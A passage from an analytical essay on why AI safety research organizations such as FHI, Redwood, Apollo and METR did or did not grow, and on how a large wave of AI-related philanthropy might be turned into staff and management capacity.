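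The histories of two related organizations suggest that both the faculty's rules and FHI's own conduct mattered. Leaving the university evidently allowed GovAI to grow, since it had 40 people on McAleese's 2025 list, as many as FHI had at its peak. FHI's staff considered leaving too, but they valued the connection with Oxford. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied humanity's long-term future, stayed in the same faculty yet outlasted FHI. Its work looked more like ordinary academic research, which may have made it easier for the faculty to manage.

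Two other events damaged FHI's prospects but came too late to explain its fall in headcount. The businessman Sam Bankman-Fried, who had promised large donations for work on the long-term future, went bankrupt in late 2022. In January 2023, a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and the university suspended him for several months while it investigated. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part in the decision.

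FHI is therefore good evidence that administration can stop a well-funded research group from hiring. But the university was the one short of administrative capacity, and FHI could not solve this by recruiting more operations staff.

### Redwood's rapid expansion

Redwood Research had six or seven staff in mid-2021 and planned to double the number of technical staff every six months. It achieved the first doubling by January 2022 and had about 20 people by the middle of the year, many of them interns or part-timers. By late 2023 it had shrunk to four full-time staff, and later to two.

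Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, the two who remained, say in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that money for AI safety research and talented applicants both seemed plentiful when Redwood set its target. They also say Redwood expected to be better than other groups at finding productive ways to manage a large amount of research.

Redwood's first big project tried to build a filter that would reliably stop a language model from continuing a story with an injury. Shlegeris thinks it went surprisingly badly and that Redwood should have started with a project that took a month. By the end of 2022, the leaders had also lost much of their faith in interpretability, Redwood's other main line of research. People who had joined to do this work left, partly because they wanted to and partly because Shlegeris wanted them to. Confusion about the basic ideas held up another project in 2023,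 so adding people to it achieved little.

Redwood's chief executive at the time also blamed management. He said publicly that growing too quickly was the organization's most important error so far and had strained leaders with little management experience. He attributed Redwood's low research output in substantial part to weak management practices and the wrong organizational structure. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy was one of two people who had raised concerns with him several times.

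His testimony is unusually strong because he was criticizing his own decisions. The case also resembles the Penrose effect, but Redwood hired the researchers first and then found that it could not direct them well. It was not kept from hiring researchers by an unfilled management post.

An operations head could not have solved that problem. Shlegeris thinks a larger Redwood would have worked much better if either Ethan Perez or Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, had joined. Redwood had serious talks with each before they chose to work at AI companies. Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez knew less about running experiments in 2022 than he does now. If Shlegeris is right, Redwood mainly lacked an experienced research leader.

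The change of research direction is the main alternative explanation, but it is hard to separate from management because deciding what to study is one of a research leader's most important jobs. Shlegeris's main lesson is that an organization should work out what it wants to do, and what it is good at, before hiring many people.

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn suggested that Redwood's reversal was one of the disappointments that had made funders more cautious about new organizations. He thought caution was the wrong lesson, because Redwood had at least trained many talented researchers. If funders did become more cautious, poor management at one organization could have made it harder for others to raise money.

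### Small on purpose

Redwood's small size in late 2023 was partly a choice. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had begun to work on AI control, and they thought AI companies would have to implement the methods. They planned to publish a first paper, promote it, then dissolve Redwood and join the companies. So they had little reason to recruit, and employees who asked about job security were told they had none.

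Greenblatt also thought more people would make the research worse at that stage. In his experience, a project moves faster when a few people take responsibility for all of it, because they spend less time waiting for one another. The first control paper took about four months, with an average of two or three people working on it. A later paper, on controlling AI agents that take many actions in a row, took 16 or 17 months while people joined and left.

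The two papers are an imperfect comparison of small and large teams because the first used an existing set of programming problems that happened to suit the experiment, while the second needed a complicated new test environment. For part of that time, only one person worked on the second paper full-time. Still, Greenblatt's reasoning shows why a funded group with plenty of applicants might sensibly choose not to grow, even if it could find a good manager.

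Shlegeris and Greenblatt eventually dropped the plan to dissolve Redwood. When they recorded the podcast in 2025, Redwood had 12 full-time employees and intended to hire more. This growth followed the success of the control research, which gave new staff clearer projects to work on. They do not connect it with a manager or an operations head joining.

By then, Redwood's leaders were worried about other limits. They thought some safety researchers at Anthropic might do more good at Redwood, but Shlegeris was not confident enough to urge them to leave. He also hesitated to spend $1 million on a dataset because he was unsure of future funding. Coefficient's $36 million grant in November 2025 should have made such spending easier, but he still had to decide whom to recruit.

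### A chief operating officer from the start

Apollo Research grew almost as fast as Redwood had and kept growing. It launched in May 2023, and its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, joined soon afterwards. A year after the launch, Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. It had prioritized setting up robust processes before it expanded, and said that new employees could typically contribute to its main projects within a week or two. It hired five more people in the second half of 2024.

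Apollo had no trouble attracting good people, but for much of this time it lacked secure funding. In its first year, it raised money from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts. Even so, it could not always make offers quickly, promise that the money would last or match the salaries candidates expected, and some candidates went to companies instead. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports that the preferred candidates for all five later posts accepted, but that Apollo still paid uncompetitive salaries and wanted more money to hire.

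Apollo's leaders complained that fundraising left them too little time for technical work and managing people. It was the only major problem from the first year that they had not solved by December 2024. Apollo then had enough money for an average of nine months and was looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million on a recurring basis.

If the director with forty hours spends 15 hours a week on fundraising, and each researcher needs 3 hours of guidance, fundraising takes the time that could have gone to guiding five researchers. To outsiders, the group appears to lack managers. It could hire a fundraiser or another manager, but a three-year grant would free the same hours without a new hire.

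Apollo and Redwood both roughly doubled from six or seven people in less than a year. Apollo had an experienced operator and prepared its procedures before it grew, while Redwood's leaders later thought their management had been too weak. This fits the view that good management lets a group grow without becoming dysfunctional.

However, Apollo and Redwood differed in other ways. Apollo began two years later, when more people had trained for the field, and its shortage of money may have forced it to hire more carefully. It made some of the same research mistakes as Redwood, such as trying to build a new interpretability method in about nine months. But Apollo cut one overambitious project down to a smaller question and continued, whereas Redwood lost confidence in entire lines of research.

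Akin's arrival also can't show whether management was the reason Apollo Research grew, because the organization was too new to have an earlier period of slow growth for comparison. Apollo still lists him as its chief operating officer in 2026, so there is no period after his departure to examine.

Like FAR.AI, Apollo Research spent its early years under a fiscal sponsor. In December 2024 it planned to become independent the following quarter, but it did not announce until January 2026 that it was leaving to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It was still expanding. According to Apollo's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it had opened a San Francisco office with three people and hoped to have at least ten there by the end of the year.

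FAR.AI's operations hires may have contributed to its growth, but it advertised for at least one of them, the head of people, because it already planned to grow. It was also raising large grants. This evidence doesn't show how big it would have become with fewer operations staff.

### Waiting for money or researchers

MATS has had more applicants than places since 2022. Its mentors also had room for more participants in winter 2023–24, which points mainly to a shortage of money. Kidd's complaint about cautious funders fits this, although he was writing about the field in general.

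In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd also credits a workshop in the winter of 2021–22 with helping MATS grow. He thinks that without it he would have struggled to meet the right people and impress them. His contacts may therefore have mattered as much as his skill in enlarging the programme.

METR had the opposite problem. Beth Barnes said it could raise the money to grow but could not find the researchers. METR offers high salaries, so low pay is a less likely explanation than it would be at Apollo, though AI companies may still offer more. A better hiring team might help METR recruit faster, but nobody has reported a change in its growth after an operations hire.

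### Seven organizations compared

| Organization | Staff | Money and applicants | Limit named by its leaders | Effect of a manager or operations head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 4 at first, about 40 before the pandemic, closed in 2024 | Both from 2018 | The faculty's administration, and FHI's poor relations with it | None visible: the same senior operator saw the rise and the fall |
| GovAI | Under 40 inside FHI, 40 in 2025 | Unclear | The faculty's restrictions, until it left | Unknown |
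| Redwood | 6 or 7 in 2021, about 20 in 2022, then 2, and 12 in 2025 | Both in 2021–22 | Growth before it had a clear direction; weak management | Two possible research leaders did not join |
| Apollo | 7 to 15 in eight months, then 5 more hires | Applicants, but too little secure money | Fundraising, which took time from management | Grew after its operating chief joined, with no earlier period to compare |
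| FAR.AI | 6 in 2022, about 30 in 2025, later over 40 | Probably both | None | Operations hires and grants came together |
| MATS | 20 in 2025 | Applicants, but too little money in 2023–24 | Money | Unknown |
| METR | 31 in 2025, about 35 in 2026 | Money, but too few researchers | Researchers | Unknown |

None of the seven organizations clearly meets all three tests. The best evidence would be a group that had money and good applicants, said it could not grow without a manager or operations head, and then grew soon after finding one. FHI and Redwood come closest, since both had money and interested applicants, and people in charge at both blamed administration or management. But FHI needed someone who could maintain good relations with a university, and Redwood needed someone who could choose and lead research, neither of which is what an employer usually means by a shortage of operations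 staff.

An organization's main obstacle can also change within a few years, so its answer to a survey may depend on when it was asked. FHI went from having too little money to having a grant it could not spend. Redwood expanded too quickly, then chose to stay small, and later worried about whom it could persuade to join.

These seven organizations are a poor sample of the field because all of them became well known, and even FHI lasted nearly 19 years. An organization that closed within months because of poor management would probably have left little public record. Coordinal's post-mortem is one of the few detailed accounts by a small group that failed. There is even less record of people who never started an organization because they could not find a partner to run it.

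The bias probably makes a shortage of organizers look less serious than it is. Writing an annual update takes time, and a director overloaded with administration is unlikely to produce one, so groups that already have good operations staff are more likely to appear in this comparison. A group of eight that searched for a chief operating officer for a year, gave up and stayed at eight would have no closure or growth to report.

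The existing accounts are also slanted. Apollo's updates ask for donations, so its leaders had a reason to describe their problem as one that donors could solve. Most of FHI's story comes from former staff, while the university said very little. Redwood's leaders were looking back several years later and admitted it was hard to know what general lesson to draw.

Funders could assemble a much better sample from their own files. Grant applications often state how many people a group plans to hire, and later reports show how many it hired. A funder could compare the two numbers for every group it supported in a given year, including those that closed. It could then ask the groups that fell short which posts they had been unable to fill, and check whether hiring picked up after they filled them.

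## What would a large rise in funding change?

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the original forecast of about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy. The forecast has made the supposed shortage of organizers look urgent, because a field that suddenly has several times as much money can no longer get by with its existing managers and needs more people who can turn the money into working teams.

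### Where the $37 billion comes from

Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three sources of money. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion at the company's May valuation of $850 billion. Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be about $90 billion if, as Ransohoff assumed, they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion. Shares that Anthropic's employees had set aside for charity, together with the company's matching gifts, added roughly $60 billion. If the donors spend a tenth of the $370 billion total each year, they will give $37 billion a year to all causes combined, including AI safety. That is about 6% of what Americans already give to charity.

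The tenth is Ransohoff's guess, based on yearly payouts of 5–9% of assets at foundations and 20–25% at donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets a tax deduction when the money goes in and decides later where it should go. Ransohoff's higher estimate is about $100 billion a year, if both companies double in value and the donors spend 15%.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, has quoted a similar figure of around $40 billion, but TNW described it as Ransohoff's model restated by the organization that expects to benefit most.

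### Pledged, sellable and given

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, set out what the company, its staff and its founders have promised. At the offer price, the promises come to about $248 billion:

| Pledge | Value at $83 a share | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable |
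| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| 80% of the founders' shares | $112 billion | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Ransohoff had counted $150 billion from Anthropic's founders and employees, whose pledges are now worth $178 billion. With the new Public Benefit Fund, and the OpenAI Foundation still at $220 billion, the total rises to about $470 billion. A tenth of that each year is $47 billion.

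These sums change with the share price. The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November. On 4 December, Fortune reported that they were about 45% above the offer price, which would make the same pledges worth about $360 billion.

The promises also differ in how binding they are. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable. According to *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (Gamboa, 2026), the company owns the Public Benefit Fund and could use it to pay people harmed by AI. Some of that money may therefore never reach a nonprofit.

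The known gifts are much smaller. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. It has promised $50 million to charities around San Francisco, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes. It has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. None of this money funds a safety research group. These figures exclude employees' private gifts. Some employees have had cash since February, when Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares.

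### How many jobs could the money pay for?

The amount that reaches AI safety depends on how fast the donors spend and what they care about. The table starts from Ransohoff's $370 billion and assumes AI safety receives 5% of it. The last column divides AI safety's share by $250,000, the cost of an employee in the earlier examples.

| Share of assets spent each year | All causes | AI safety, at 5% | Posts it could pay for |
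|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | $4.4 billion | $220 million | About 900 |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | $925 million | 3,700 |
| 10% | $37 billion | $1.85 billion | 7,400 |

The funders on Manifund's list gave roughly $580 million to AI safety in 2025, so the extra money would range from about 40% of that total to more than three times that total. Donors who resemble Coefficient could give far more than 5% to AI safety, since about 40% of Coefficient's grants that year went there. But some of the money would pay for computing or buildings, which create few jobs.

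Even the lowest row would pay for almost as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025.

### The case for small, early grants

EA Funds concluded that the field would become short of organizations rather than money, and opened the Transformative AI Fund to help create them. The fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $42,000. The new fund's grants will typically be under $150,000, and it expects to make none above $1 million for the foreseeable future.

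EA Funds argues that a quick first grant should persuade more people to found something, because someone with a safe job must otherwise weigh it against months of uncertain fundraising. Large funders can then support the projects that work. EA Funds says that $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens, and it expects most grants to achieve little while a few succeed spectacularly. It also takes applications for any idea, because funders who start from their own list of wanted projects will miss ideas they never thought of.

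This argument is persuasive about the number of attempts, but small grants will absorb little of the money in the next year or two. In the earlier example, each attempt to found an organization created four jobs on average. At that rate, filling 900 posts would take 225 attempts, while McAleese's list shows about 11 new technical groups a year. The fund began with about $1 million, enough for 40 grants of $25,000. Mehta's complaint about grants that are too small for the work also applies here.

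Most of the early growth would therefore have to come from existing organizations. For the nonprofit that wants to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year, the new staff would cost around $10 million a year, less than a third of Redwood's grant from Coefficient. But if nobody can manage more than six people well, the nonprofit would also need about seven more managers, and some of its managers would have to manage other managers for the first time. If it promoted researchers to those jobs, it would lose some of the research it was trying to expand.

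The philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), doubts that the charity sector needs more start-ups. It wants funders to merge successful groups doing similar work, give them good shared business operations, and expand a smaller number of them. AI safety would then need fewer founders and fewer separate finance teams. But the larger organizations would need the experienced managers whom employers say they can't find, and the field would lose some of its variety.

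### Will the money come, and come here?

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, thinks the forecast could be far too high. He discussed it with Berger in July, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Reich said that wealthy people have usually given about 1% or 1.5% a year, even after earlier waves of new fortunes. Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly, puts the usual rate at 1.2%, which would cut the forecast from $37 billion to $4.4 billion.

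Allardice's figure is the share of everything rich people own, whereas Ransohoff's 10% applies to money already owned by a nonprofit or promised to charity. Allardice's lower rate therefore suggests that the founders, who can still change their minds, may give little, but it is a poor guide to shares that employees have irrevocably donated.

Donated shares can also sit unused. Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout, and Reich fears that busy young donors will leave their money in them for years. Berger replied that these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich accepted an average of 15–20%, but pointed out that some people empty their accounts quickly while others never do.

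The OpenAI Foundation is the largest single source in Ransohoff's total and may be the slowest to give its money away. It has no legal minimum payout, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and its wealth is mostly on paper. It plans to give away at least $1 billion this year, which is less than 0.5% of $220 billion.

Donors who believe that AI will soon transform the world may give faster than usual, because they have little reason to save money for later generations to give. Coefficient is already on track to give $2 billion this year, more than twice its 2025 total, as Berger told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger wants donors who have cash now to spend it before the larger sums arrive, partly to build organizations that can use those sums.

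Much of the new money will go to causes other than AI safety. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that charities for the global poor and for wild animals are preparing for it. Coefficient has raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion.

Some AI safety organizations would refuse part of the money or struggle to get it. To be impartial and be seen as impartial, METR accepts no funding from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and in practice it has usually been stricter. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes this policy and predicts that groups that oppose Anthropic's strategy, such as PauseAI, will receive little. Groups that run evaluations or do alignment research seem much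 more likely to benefit, though the public may trust them less if they take the money. The groups that receive the most could then be short of managers while others are still short of money.

An organization that hires before its grants arrive risks not receiving the money. Many nonprofits lost grants they had counted on from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund when his company collapsed in 2022. Anthropic has real revenue, and donors' lawfully earned shares should not be subject to the repayment claims that followed that collapse, but a fall in the share price could still halve a promised grant. GiveDirectly has prepared more cautiously. It spent months finding the main obstacles to rapid growth, then built up its supply of the mobile phones that poor households need to receive its payments. An AI safety group could similarly set up its payroll, hiring tests and legal entity, then wait for a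 signed grant before recruiting 40 people.

### Spending through organizations that already exist

Donors don't have to wait for new AI safety organizations. Berger thinks that plenty of existing charitable work could appeal to the new donors, and that people in Silicon Valley overlook much of it. Reich suggested giving to universities, which he said could absorb $100 million or even $1 billion relatively quickly.

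Funding a new research group at a university may not avoid the shortage of operations staff, even though the university already has payroll, lawyers and buildings. FHI's grant at Oxford, for example, went unspent. Universities can probably use more money for AI safety, but a donor should first find out who will process the appointments.

An essay on the blog The Counterfactual proposes spending billions on media and politics, where the necessary firms already exist. A donor could immediately hire experienced producers and lobbyists, who would bring their own managers and accountants. A blockbuster film costs $200–300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety, spent $310,000.

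The essay is right that this would absorb money without requiring many new AI safety staff, but it might not work. The essay's example, a well-reviewed film about AI made with an Oscar-winning director, earned $713,480 in American cinemas, or about 64,000 tickets. Someone who understands AI risk would also have to choose the message, supervise the agencies and notice when a campaign is failing. American law bars charities from taking part in election campaigns, so shares in a donor-advised fund could not pay for them.

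None of this would create many research jobs either. The essay recommends copying the Generator Residency in other cities because the field is short of operations managers, recruiters and fundraisers. It also recommends hiring people to place fellows in permanent posts.

### Could higher pay bring in managers?

If managers from other sectors stay away because AI safety nonprofits pay too little, more funding could solve part of the shortage by itself. The higher salaries would cost little compared with the value of the research they might make possible. In the example of the director with forty hours, hiring an operations head made room for four more researchers, even though the new hire took up some of the director's time. Paying that operations head $100,000 more than usual would add $25,000 to the cost of each extra researcher, a tenth of the original $250,000. A group with a large grant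 and a long-vacant operations post has strong reason to offer the higher salary.

Higher offers increase the number of managers only if employers look outside the field. Suppose ten groups compete for the same six insiders and each raises its offer by $100,000. Six posts are filled, four stay empty, and every group's budget is higher. If two of the groups hire from a hospital or a software company instead, eight posts are filled. Outside hiring should work fairly quickly for accountants, lawyers and recruiters, whose skills transfer well. It would take longer for a chief operating officer who has to represent the founder on strategy. How much longer depends on whether people learn the field in weeks, as some employers say, or in months.

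High salaries did not bring METR enough researchers, but higher pay should attract managers and operations staff more easily than research leaders. Thousands of people have run a finance department or managed a team of 60, whereas few anywhere have led research on dangerous AI. The Counterfactual essay suggests offering senior researchers at AI companies $500,000 to $1 million to move into safety research. If a few of them accepted and were willing to supervise others, they could relieve the shortage of scientific supervisors that Teichman found.

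Raising one person's pay at a nonprofit can also lead the rest of the staff to ask for more. If a group of 40 gives its new chief operating officer an extra $100,000 and the other 39 employees then ask for an extra $50,000 each, granting their requests will cost almost $2 million a year. Some employers also say that low salaries screen for commitment, so those who raise pay will need to test for it in other ways.

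Other organizations will compete for the same people. Charities in every cause will want to grow at once, and the new funders need staff of their own, including grantmakers, who are already scarce. Reich observed that rich donors want to be effective, to spend everything in their lifetimes and to avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Coefficient already has about 180 employees, and the OpenAI Foundation hired one of Coefficient's senior grantmakers, Jacob Trefethen.

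Some of the newly wealthy might also become organizers. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will become millionaires. Some of them have managed teams at a company that grew extremely fast, and they could afford to work for a nonprofit salary or none, but nobody yet knows how many want to.

### AI tools for administration and management

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could reduce the need for operations staff before the new money arrives. They can draft a job advertisement, match invoices to grants, summarize a week of project notes, or request a missing signature. An agent might have handled many of the 308 emails about FHI's small grant, though it could not have ended the hiring freeze.

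As a rough estimate, if agents halve the 20 hours that the director with forty hours spends on administration, the director has 30 hours for guidance, enough for 10 researchers instead of 6. Nobody has to find, train or manage an operations head.

However, the same tools also speed up research. Suppose agents let each researcher finish experiments twice as fast. The director then has more results to check and more decisions to make, so each researcher needs 5 hours of guidance and the limit falls back to 6 researchers. The group does perhaps twice as much research, but it adds no jobs and its shortage of supervision is as bad as before. If agents could also check most of the results, guidance might drop to 2 hours per researcher and the limit would rise to 15. The effect on research jobs therefore depends mostly on whether AI saves more of the supervisor's time than faster research uses up.

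Evidence from actual use would be better than such arithmetic, but most of what organizations have announced concerns adoption. Gamboa reports that in October 2026 Anthropic released a version of its assistant for nonprofits, which it had designed with 30 of them. Anthropic also expanded Claude Corps, which places fellows inside nonprofits to help them use AI, and added consultants for shorter projects. This suggests that many nonprofits can't start using the software without help. Somebody has to decide which records an agent may see, connect it to the accounts and check its work, and in a small group this adds to the workload of the operations staff or the founder.

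AI safety organizations probably need less of this help, since their staff work with AI every day, but they were still recruiting organizers in 2026. LawAI wanted a director of operations or chief operating officer, Kairos advertised ten posts, and EA Funds was about to hire someone to run operations across all its funds. The advertisements don't show whether AI reduced the number of people these employers needed, but the employers evidently did not expect software to replace the person in charge.

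AI also gives research groups a way to spend money without hiring. A team of six with an extra $10 million could buy computing time and run many more AI agents on its experiments instead of recruiting 40 people. Much of the new money would then pay for research without creating many research jobs, which would ease the shortage of managers and operations staff. The head of research would still have to decide which experiments should get the computing time.
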